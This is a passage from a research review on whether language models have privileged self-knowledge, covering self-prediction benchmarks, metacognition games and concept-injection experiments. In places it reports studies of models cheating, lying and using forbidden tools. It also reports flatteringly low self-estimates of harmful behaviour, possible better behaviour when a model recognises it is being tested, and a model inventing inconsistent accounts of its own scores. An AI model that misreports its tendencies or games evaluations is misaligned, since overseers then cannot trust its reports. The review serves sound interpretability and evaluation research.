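| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | – | – | +0.28 |
| The exact questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | – |

More information helped, but even when shown the exact questions, models typically reached only about 27% of the noise ceiling. By comparison, the average of the other models' measured behaviour, which can be calculated without asking the target model anything, correlated at 0.53 with the target's behaviour.

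The models may have predicted their behaviour accurately but imagined different situations from the ones in the benchmark. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured behaviour in those. Self-reports matched the new scenarios better than the benchmark on the demographic bias evaluation (0.53 against 0.35), but not on sycophancy or cheating. Behaviour in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the benchmark. So a model given only a description might have scored badly even if it knew exactly how it would act in the situations it imagined.

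Explaining the measurement procedure in detail, without showing the questions, didn't help the smaller models and sometimes made their predictions worse. One Gemini model predicted that it would cheat 75% of the time. When the prompt explained that cheating meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%.

The benefit of seeing measured rates doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge either, because the analyst used the rates better than the models did. The analyst might be better at reading such records, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read their own records and each other's. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another model's.

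### How much was there to know?

A self-advantage can only appear where models behave differently, so Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of behaviour that is specific to a model as

Model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is 0.56. The estimates were about 0.04 for exam accuracy, 0.10 for cheating, 0.76 for demographic bias and 0.97 for the airline agent's policy violations.

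The lack of a self-advantage on exam accuracy is therefore almost no evidence against self-knowledge, since even a model with perfect self-knowledge could barely have beaten an outsider. The low scores do show that models failed to report even the pattern they shared. The other models' average accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the target's, while self-reports from a description had a correlation of only 0.06.

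The formula gives an upper limit on what a model could know about itself, because a model may have stable quirks that it cannot report. This limit also depends on which other models are in the comparison. The airline figure comes from only seven test conditions, too few to say much about any one model. The bias evaluation is probably the most informative, with 33 conditions and a large model-specific share, although the measurements for five of the twelve entries were too noisy to use. There, models that saw the exact questions scored 0.26 whether they were asked about themselves or about AI in general.

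### "You" or "capable AI agents in general"

Across all nine evaluations, asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. The difference (0.28 versus 0.24) was not statistically significant, but asking the model about itself should have worked clearly better if the model had much self-knowledge.

The 0.35 for other models' self-descriptions is less damaging than it looks, because averaging many models' answers cancels out some of their errors, while the target's score uses only its own answers. A fairer test compares each model's answers with every model's behaviour, one at a time. In that test, a model's answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of 0.02.

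We can roughly check whether similarity between models explains such a small gap. Suppose two models' rates correlate at 0.5, which is probably an overestimate, since the average of all the other models reached only 0.53. If a model's answers reflected only its own behaviour plus noise, and correlated with that behaviour at 0.27, they should correlate with the other model's behaviour at about 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.14. The observed correlation was 0.25, which suggests that the answers come mostly from knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

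The descriptions addressed the model as "you", so a model asked about AI in general may have imagined itself anyway. To address this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. Among the six smaller models, the score from a description was 0.07 when the question asked about "you" and 0.06 when it asked about a typical AI assistant. With the exact questions instead of a description, the scores were 0.37 and 0.38.

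Changing the subject of the question made no difference in these pairs, but rewording the prompt lowered the correlation for the question about AI in general from 0.19 to 0.06, even though the facts and their order stayed the same. Blandfort and Pawar call the new version a worse prompt. When correlations are this small, a seemingly neutral change of wording can matter more than the variable a tester is studying.

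Some results hinted at self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions made from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, though this might just reflect a better reading of the questions. In preliminary tests, when models predicted a named model's exam results, their predictions fitted their own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). A model may start to work out the answer as it reads a question, then use how well that goes to predict the result of whichever model the tester names. Blandfort and Pawar accept that this would be a kind of privileged information, but the model doesn't treat it as being about itself. The self-advantage on exam accuracy in those preliminary tests also nearly vanished under the final test conditions.

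The larger models' self-reports were not significantly better than the smaller models', though the results don't rule out a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn about AI assistants from text and have had little reason to learn about themselves. *LLMs don’t know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports some quick experiments that fit this explanation. The latest Claude and OpenAI models could identify their family but not their version or tier without the system prompt that normally tells them. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Haiku 5.5 also gave similar estimates of their own general capability. The models barely revised their estimates when they had web access and could run code to test themselves.

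### The flattering shift

Asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, changed the rates it predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, predictions for "you" were 15 percentage points lower when the models were given a description and 9 points lower when they were given the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, the models predicted higher rates for themselves. On the bias evaluation, where neither direction is plainly flattering, the two predictions were almost the same.

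Models' answers about themselves were sometimes both more flattering and more accurate than their answers about AI in general. On average, models given only a description of the cheating evaluation underestimated their own rate by 2 points, but their figures for AI in general were 31 points above their own rate. When given the exact questions for the lying evaluation, they overestimated their own rate by 15 points, and their figures for AI in general were 28 points too high. Overall, though, self-reports from a description were 19 points too low, so a model's claim that it would never do something is weak evidence. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison with AI in general after seeing the test results, and they describe it as exploratory.

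The wording may also change how the model interprets the question. It may treat "Would you change your answer?" as a question about its policy and answer "I would not", but treat a question about a typical assistant as a request to estimate frequency. In the experiment with reworded descriptions, 72% of individual answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question was changed.

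### Rates, comparisons and permission to abstain

A forced comparison avoids part of this problem, because the model only has to say which of two situations would make it more likely to act. When models were given only a description, the average correlation was 0.22 for comparisons and 0.04 for a direct question about the rate. The difference was especially clear on the forbidden-tool evaluation, where comparisons scored 0.21 but every model answered 0% for every condition when asked directly. However, a question about AI in general scored 0.26, so the models may have used only general knowledge to answer the comparisons.

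If models were hiding what they knew, a more discreet question might bring it out. Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique in which the model says only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour reveals the answer without an explicit admission. The average correlation was 0.00. A question written in slang, which added that models do this all the time, raised Llama 4 Maverick's correlation to 0.47 on the forbidden-tool evaluation but didn't work for the other models they tried. Choosing each small model's best standard setting in hindsight would have raised the self-report score by only 0.07 on average.

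The permitted answers can matter much more than this. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values they favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. When the abstract questions forced Llama 3.1 405B to choose between two values, its stated ranking correlated at about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. When it could also answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" to the abstract questions, but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

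When the models could abstain in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings, so abstaining on the abstract questions removes weak preferences and makes the stated ranking more reliable. In the dilemmas, however, abstaining can leave too few choices for a meaningful ranking. A tester could use these results to argue that a model's statements match its actions fairly well or not at all.

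### One conversation or two?

A model may also see its own earlier self-report before it acts. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models questionnaires and then behavioural tasks. They compared the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, with questions about intentions and attitudes towards the specific task. For a broad item, the model reports whether it sees itself as cautious, while for a specific one it rates the statement "I intend to flip cards carefully" before a risky card game.

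Within a single conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in tasks about risk, sycophancy and honesty. The most predictive Big Five traits reached only about 0.07. These correlations compare runs of the same model with different random seeds, temperatures and system prompts, so they show whether the model's statements and actions vary together, not whether its statements correctly describe how it differs from other models.

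When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the behavioural task to a separate conversation, the relationship between questionnaire answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. They found that models tend to adopt whatever policy a questionnaire asks them to evaluate, so the questions may have helped to produce the behaviour that the answers seemed to predict. The relationship survived for implicit bias, although a model gave more stereotyped answers when it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias (a correlation of −0.59 in the shared conversation).

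A questionnaire written for humans may also cover the wrong topics for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes 300 new questions about habits such as needless refusals and unrequested detail. Verbosity was still the only factor on which self-reports matched behaviour, so borrowed human vocabulary isn't the only cause of the mismatch.

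### Tendencies and single responses

A model could accurately predict its next response without accurately describing how it usually behaves. Blandfort and Pawar gave models the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its own individual responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between their self-reported and measured tendencies hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. Training models on records of their tendency to agree improved their predictions of that tendency, but the improvement didn't extend consistently to the other evaluations or to predictions from exact questions.

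Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the reason is that a model's activations may already represent its coming response to a prompt, so training only has to teach the model to read that information out. But the rate at which it gives in on chemistry or law questions is spread across many conversations and may not be represented in any single pass through the model. If it isn't, training can only teach the model to memorise the rate. They haven't tested this, but a linear probe for the rate would be a good start.

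Their negative results therefore don't contradict evidence that models can predict single responses, and they aren't evidence about whether a model can report its current activations. They also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know how often it lies from one that always denies lying, because the two could produce identical transcripts. Models that recognise an evaluation may behave better in it than they would elsewhere, in which case an honest prediction about ordinary use would look wrong.

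### Should the model be allowed to reason in writing?

Binder et al. and Naphade et al. forbid written reasoning. If a model wrote out its response before predicting it, anyone who saw the text could make the same prediction, so a correct prediction would not be evidence of privileged access.

But forbidding the model to reason also makes some questions, such as those about a long story, almost impossible for it to answer, and failing them doesn't show that it lacks self-knowledge. A tester could instead let the model reason, then give the transcript to an outsider and see whether the outsider predicts the model's behaviour equally well. A company that only wants accurate forecasts of that behaviour has little reason to forbid reasoning.

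Blandfort and Pawar could compare how much reasoning helped models predict their own behaviour and AI behaviour in general in three cases. In two of them, it helped with AI behaviour in general at least as much. The table shows how the correlation changed when they turned on a low level of reasoning and models saw the exact questions.

| Model | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
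| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.19 | +0.28 |

Reasoning can also change the behaviour being predicted, so they treated each reasoning setting as a separate model. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5 refused one question about its record on the forbidden-tool evaluation, but it answered the same question with reasoning on. Blandfort and Pawar propose making models write out a response and then turn it into a prediction. Although this would break Binder and colleagues' rule, it would show whether models can simulate themselves but don't unless told to.

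### Saying or acting

Ackerman argues that testers should avoid self-reports, partly because training rewards models for plausible and pleasing answers. Researchers who study animals can't ask for self-reports, so they may let an animal skip a trial when it is unsure and check whether it skips the ones it would have failed.

Ackerman's Delegate Game applies this idea to language models. The model sees 50 earlier questions with its own answers and a record of which ones a teammate got right. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. If it can detect its own uncertainty, it should delegate the questions it would probably get wrong.

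A model could also delegate any question that looks hard, so Ackerman controlled for topic, question length, and, where available, human difficulty ratings and the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly in an earlier test was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Correctness is only a rough guide to confidence, so Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The best model's decisions had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with entropy.

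Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were about the same questions. In most cases, their stated confidence depended more on superficial signs of difficulty, and less on entropy, than their decisions in the game did. This is fairly good evidence that a model's decisions can reveal something that its answers to direct questions don't.

Decisions to delegate have their own biases, however. Some models were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had got every earlier question right, and several delegated questions with numerical answers more often although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. When Claude Opus 4.1 could explain its choices, it invented different scores for itself in different explanations, such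 as 22% and 64%, and sometimes contradicted its own reasoning.

In the original game, the model could write either an answer or the letter that meant "delegate", so it might also have succeeded by writing whichever response was strongest, without assessing its confidence. Ackerman tried a version in which the model first decided only whether to answer or delegate, then saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

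In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt tells it that the answer was wrong and to choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman also measured how often they did so when the prompt said only that the response had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the best achieved only about half of the possible increase. Less insistent wording made models change their answers less often, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

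Ackerman considered whether the models were choosing at random, picking implausible answers or adding noise to their decisions. Results for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fitted none of these explanations on either set of multiple-choice questions. For example, when these models changed their answer, they tended to pick their original second choice, even though nobody had trained them for the task. Grok 3 did poorly on short-answer versions of this game. Yet when it delegated questions in the other game, it sometimes volunteered the answer it would have given, and that answer was often right.

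Neither game compares the model with an outsider, such as another model. Models find many of the same questions hard, so another model's record of right and wrong answers might predict which questions the tested model delegates about as well as the tested model's own record does. In the Second Chance Game, a model could avoid its earlier answer by assuming it had chosen what most models would choose. Ackerman could test both possibilities by adding other models' answers to the controls.

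## Could the right answer be read from the text alone?

Testers can check whether a self-report required privileged access by giving the text to an outside system, such as another language model or just a linear probe, and seeing whether it does as well as the original model.

### Guessing the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan's temperature examples show why it matters to check whether the text alone gives away the answer. In one, Gemini was running at a high temperature and denied having a temperature setting. It did better when it could judge from a sentence it had just written. In one correct answer, it cited its own "whimsical" phrasing as a sign of a high temperature.

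Song and colleagues, whose definition of introspection requires a model to do better than an outsider, suspected that models were judging how creative the sentence was. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or simply a sentence. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 runs per model. After writing the sentence, the model had to say whether its temperature was HIGH or LOW.

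The answers mostly followed the requested style. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Three of them also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants, though this effect was smaller.

In a second study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared three kinds of judgement:

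- **Self-reflection:** the model judges its temperature straight after writing the sentence.
- **Within-model prediction:** the same model sees the sentence in a new conversation, along with the style and subject requested.
- **Across-model prediction:** a different model gets that same information.

Accuracy was no better than chance, and self-reflection did no better than the other two.

If the models relied on style, we would expect them to score near chance. Each style appeared equally often at low and high temperatures, so a model that always answered HIGH for crazy sentences and LOW for factual ones would get exactly half right. The study is therefore good evidence that these self-reports are unreliable, but weaker evidence that no model could beat an outsider at this task, because a self-advantage is hard to detect when all scores are near chance.

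In principle, a model could judge its own temperature better than another model reading the same text. Temperature takes effect after the model has calculated its output probabilities, so it can't influence the activations until the software feeds a chosen word back in. The model could then detect that the software keeps choosing words to which the model had assigned low probabilities. Another model would estimate those probabilities less precisely.

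### Labels computed from activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked models about their activations instead. They borrowed the idea of neurofeedback, in which people watch a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. Their reporting test works like this:

1. The researchers give the model short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour and record its activations at one layer, averaged over the words of each sentence.
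2. They choose a direction in the activations, which is a list of weights, and calculate a weighted sum for each sentence.
3. Sentences that score above the median get the label 1, and the rest get 0.
4. They put many sentences and their labels in a prompt, which describes the label as a score for the "activation of your brain".
5. The model sees a new sentence and has to predict its label.

Suppose a model had only two activations per sentence, with values of 2 and 1, and the weights were 0.6 and 0.8. The score would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the median were 1.5, the label would be 1. The prompt never mentions the weights or the activations, so the model has to work out what the labels mean from the examples.

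Some of the directions came from a linear probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. Others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The first component captures the largest share of the variation, and each later one captures less.

Llama-3.1-8B's predictions improved as it was given more examples. They were best for the morality direction and better for early components than for late ones. A linear classifier with access to all the activations did much better than the model. Li, Xiong and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some but not most of their activations, which they described as "only a small subset" in the abstract of the conference version.

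### Shuffled labels and word vectors

Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass this test by understanding the sentences. One item reads "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and its immoral counterpart replaces "loved" with "hated". If a direction tracks morality, the labels will mostly match ordinary moral judgements. The model can then learn from the examples that one label means "acceptable" and the other "wrong", as any reader could.

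To remove this cue, they randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe, so the probe learned an arbitrary direction. The rest of the procedure stayed the same. The labels in the prompt still came from the model's activations, but they no longer matched the morality of the sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to the most-common-answer baseline. Llama-3.1-70B and a version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave similar results.

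Principal components needed a different control because they weren't trained on moral labels. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. At that point, "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. They averaged the vectors over each sentence, so the probe couldn't use word order. Given as many examples as the model, between 100 and 400, the probe predicted the labels for the first component at least as well as the model did. Results for the other components were similar.

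These vectors come from the tested model, so the probe had a little information that a reader of the text would lack. Vectors from an unrelated model would make the control cleaner, but they would probably give a similar result, since a probe that can't detect word order is using very simple features of the text.

### Are random labels a fair test?

Shuffling removes the moral cue, but it may also make the task too hard. To predict the labels, the model has to work out which direction the tester chose. Suppose the tester shows it one sentence with activations of 2 and 1, labelled 1. The rule could depend on the first activation, the second or both. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and in this experiment it saw at most 499 examples. Many directions would fit all of them but predict different labels for the next sentence, so even a model with perfect access to its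 activations might fail.

After a reviewer raised the problem of too few examples, Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Qwen model that accepts much longer prompts, and accuracy was still low. That addresses the number of examples, but a model might have access to its activations and still be bad at learning thousands of arbitrary weights from a prompt. Researchers could test this by giving the model an equally arbitrary rule about the text itself, such as a random weight for each word in the sentence. If it failed at that too, its failure with shuffled labels would be little evidence about whether it has access to its activations.

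Singh and colleagues reply that the arbitrary direction is still a real feature of the activations, and that a model could in principle predict it perfectly. This is true, but few people would expect introspection to cover every possible feature. We wouldn't say a woman can't introspect just because she can't report a weighted sum of 500 of her neurons chosen at random. People can learn to control even single neurons through neurofeedback, but as Li, Xiong and colleagues point out, those experiments typically last hours or days, while the model gets one prompt.

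The drop in accuracy also fits the conclusion of Li, Xiong and colleagues. They had found that models do worse on directions without a clear meaning, and they did not claim to have found abilities beyond those that models show when they learn other tasks from examples in a prompt. But a reader can also guess the labels for a direction with a clear meaning, so the test is least informative about the states that a model seems most likely to be able to report.

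### Controlling activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues also tested whether models could change their activations on request. After seeing the labelled examples, a model had to write a new sentence that would get a particular label, and its scores moved in the right direction. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the model could do this by writing something obviously kind. The effect was much smaller when Li, Xiong and colleagues chose the sentence themselves.

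Aoki and colleagues therefore had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model saw a score calculated from its activations, and it had to raise the score without knowing what the score measured. In other sessions, the researchers reversed the score or replaced it with random numbers. Some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across the four models and three datasets. When the probe measured how positive a sentence seemed, its readings at the middle layer rose over time even when the scores were random. Without the random condition, this rise could have been mistaken for evidence that the model was controlling its activations.

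*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) tested whether the text alone was enough by having a second model write the sentences. Most of the 42 scores were designed to be hard to guess from the text, and 100 points covered nearly the full range for ordinary sentences. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, compared with sessions that showed random scores. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts without access to those models' activations, so choosing the right words was apparently enough, even for obscure scores.

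When Baldelli and colleagues fixed the sentence, seven of ten models showed no control. For the other three, scores were up to 2 points higher when the model tried to raise them than when it tried to lower them. The choice of words can't explain this gap, so these models may have some control over their activations, but far less than the 24 points would suggest.

### Stored facts and supplied facts

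The labels in the previous tests came from a single sentence. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strongly a model represents two competing answers while it reasons, which is less obvious than those labels.

A typical prompt contains the claim that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York, followed by a question about what the capital of France is. The model has stored "Paris", but the prompt supplies "New York". Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call both representations beliefs, meaning concepts that guide the model's response, whether or not the model treats them as true.

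To measure a belief's strength, the researchers let the model reason and answer, and save its activations at many layers and words. They then copy each saved set of activations into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If "Paris" appears in the continuation, that set counts as representing Paris. The belief's dominance is the fraction of sets that count, so if 900 of 2,000 sets produce "Paris", its dominance is 0.45.

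Each dominance score was labeled low, medium or high. Each model saw 30 questions with their labels and had to predict the label for a new question without answering it. With three labels, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B scored between 42% and 54%.

Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the same labels, using only the vectors for two names. One probe received the subject and the false answer ("France" and "New York" in this example), and the other received the true and false answers ("Paris" and "New York"). Neither received the question or the claim about Encyclopedia Britannica.

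| Accuracy | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original mix of labels** | | | | |
| Model | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Probe: subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Probe: true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |
| **Equal numbers of each label** | | | | |
| Model | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Probe: subject and false answer | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
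| Probe: true and false answers | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

The probes did at least as well as the models in every column. Singh and colleagues suggest that the labels partly reflect how common the names are in the training data. Paris probably appears there far more often than a minor Finnish town, and this may affect how easily a false claim displaces what the model has stored.

The lower half of the table is the better guide, because some labels were much more common than others in the original test. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report the baseline of always giving the most common answer as an F1 score rather than as accuracy. Their figures imply that this baseline was about 56% accurate in at least one of the four columns, higher than any of the models' scores. With equal numbers of each label, Llama's accuracy on the false answer falls from 54% to 39%.

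However, the probes trained on 450 questions, while the models saw only 30. The comparison shows that the names contain enough information to predict the labels this well, but not that an outsider could learn to do so from 30 examples. A second language model given the same 30 examples would be a fairer comparison.

### Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' further checks

The latest version of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' paper includes such a comparison. They had Llama and Gemma each predict their own labels and the other's, on 356 of 1,000 cases where one answer clearly dominated in Gemma but not in Llama. Each model predicted its own labels better than the other's.

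This is some evidence of a self-advantage, but the selected cases all differ in the same way. If Llama and Gemma each tend to predict the labels that are common for that model in this group, both could score well without using any information about the particular question. A text-only probe trained on each model's labels and tested on these 356 cases would show how much of the difference comes from the names.

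They also checked whether models relied on how the prompt presented the false claim. When the examples and the test questions presented it differently, such as in an encyclopedia in one and an anonymous Reddit post in the other, average accuracy fell only from 47% to 45%. This rules out the presentation as the cue, but not the text cue that Singh and colleagues found, because their probes were not given the presentation.

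In the strongest check, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept the text the same but inserted activations that represented the false answer. Gemma then predicted a high dominance for that answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Across both models, inserting the false answer moved the predicted label by an average of 0.52 on the three-point scale, compared with 0.09 for an unrelated concept.

Someone who saw only the text would have given the same prediction before and after the new activations were inserted, so the models' predictions must depend on something besides the text. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be calculating its prediction from the names, in which case changing its representation of a name would change the prediction. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing could explain the shift, and say that only a study of the mechanism could show whether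 the model represents its own beliefs. They also concede that they chose the inserted activations with the same method that defined the labels, so the insertion partly changed what that method measures.

### What a text-only match proves

If a probe that sees only the text matches the model's score, the score is no longer evidence of privileged access, but this doesn't show that the model lacks it. Singh and colleagues make this point about their own results, and add that a better version of these tests might still require privileged access. The model and the probe could also reach the same score in different ways, just as two students can both get 50% on an exam by answering different questions correctly.

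Comparing the answers item by item would tell us more than comparing averages. Suppose a model and a probe each get 50 of 100 labels right. If they are the same 50, the model's reports add nothing to the probe's. If the model is right about many of the labels that the probe gets wrong, it has information that the probe lacks. That information might still come from the text, since a probe that sees only two names misses a great deal. The next step would be to try a stronger predictor that still uses only the text.

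The best possible reader would have a copy of the model and could calculate every label exactly. Aoki and colleagues exclude this reader by defining the observer as someone who knows only the model's input and output texts, but their definition doesn't limit how capable the observer may be. If a very simple probe matches the model's performance, the result is informative because almost any reader could do what the probe does. The probe's failure to match it is much weaker evidence that the model has privileged access.

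## Can a model notice a change made inside it?

An experimenter can alter a model's activations without changing its prompt. Even researchers who doubt most other tests of introspection accept that detecting such a change requires privileged access. Researchers disagree about what else a correct report shows.

### How concept injection works

Lindsey used the following procedure, shown here with "bread" as the concept:

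1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies. Do the same for 100 other words and subtract their average. The difference is the concept vector, which should represent bread rather than whatever all such requests have in common.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
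3. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. From the line break before this question until the end of the reply, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at the same layer.

Suppose a layer had only two activations per token. If they are 3 and 1 for "bread" and average 2 and 2 for the other words, the vector is the difference, (1, −1). Adding it at a strength of 2 changes a token's activations from 5 and 4 to 7 and 2, and all later layers use the new values. In a sham trial, the researcher asks the same question but adds nothing, to measure how often the model reports an injection that never happened.

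Lindsey tested nine Claude models with vectors for 50 words, at many layers and at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. The claim had to come before the concept was named or together with it, so that the model couldn't infer the injection from its own text.

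Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at its best layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, and Opus 4 did about as well. None of the standard models reported an injection in 100 sham trials. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually detected nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. After an injection of "dust", for example, the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes it denied detecting anything but revealed the concept anyway, as in "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

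The 20% is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, each with only 50 trials, so it may be too high. It is probably not far off, because Lindsey got 18% with a slightly different prompt. That prompt invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, to check whether it was saying "yes" only because that let it mention bread.

Lindsey also injected random vectors, which represent no particular concept. They had to be much larger before the model noticed any of them, and even then it noticed only 9 out of 100.

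### Lindsey's other experiments

An injected concept might make the model believe that it has read the word for that concept. To check, Lindsey showed models a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and added an unrelated concept vector over its words. In separate conversations, the model had to repeat the sentence or say what word it thought about while reading. All the models did both far better than chance, so they could distinguish the injected concept from the text. But naming the injected word doesn't require a model to notice anything unusual, since the vector could push it towards saying that word.

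In another experiment, Lindsey did not tell the model about injections. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the bread vector to the activations before the forced reply, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to check the word against what it was representing earlier, which is closer to a natural use of introspection than answering questions about injected thoughts. The injection worked best slightly past the middle of the model, at a different layer than in the test that asked about injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

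Lindsey also asked models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while they copied an unrelated sentence. The models' activations represented the word more strongly than when they were told not to think about it. This is evidence that the models have some control over their activations, but they didn't have to report anything about them.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

A model that says "yes" to everything will detect every injection, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Psychologists combine the two in a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

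d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of injection trials on which the model answers "yes", and F is the same share for sham trials. z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is −2.05. The measure assumes that every trial gives the model some amount of evidence for an injection, and that the model answers "yes" when the evidence passes a cut-off. An injection raises the evidence by d′ standard deviations on average.

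Suppose one model has a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, while another has rates of 80% and 70%. Their d′ values are −0.52 − (−2.05) = 1.53 and 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32, respectively. The first model misses most injections but is much better at telling injection trials from sham trials. On the same assumptions, the AUCs would be 0.86 and 0.59.

Lindsey compared models by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the success rate. This can rank models differently from d′, a standard measure of how well a signal is distinguished from noise. For example, suppose one model has a 50% success rate and a 30% false-alarm rate, and another has 20% and 1%. The first scores slightly higher by subtraction, with 20 points to the second's 19, but its d′ is only about 0.5, compared with about 1.5 for the second.

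The weakness of d′ is that it depends heavily on false-alarm rates close to zero, which are hard to measure. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. With 20% hits, d′ would be 1.0 if the true rate were 3% and 2.2 if it were 0.1%. Lindsey's result for Opus 4.1 is therefore clearly better than chance, but 100 sham trials can't show by how much. (The 20% also leaves out replies that detected an injection but named the wrong concept, so the plain hit rate is probably higher.)

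### Does an injection simply make the model say "yes"?

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, and sham trials can't reveal this because they have no injection. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a similar check on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and got the opposite result. They measured logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities for possible next words. When they asked about an injected thought without injecting one, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher than the logit for "YES", which made "NO" about 52 times as likely. A strong injection at the earliest layer raised "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 on that question and by 3.22 on factual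 questions whose answer was "no".

Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999. A tester who left out the factual questions could have reported a detection accuracy of 97.3%. Any rise above the model's usual preference counts as a detection in that figure, even though "NO" would on average still be about twice as likely as "YES".

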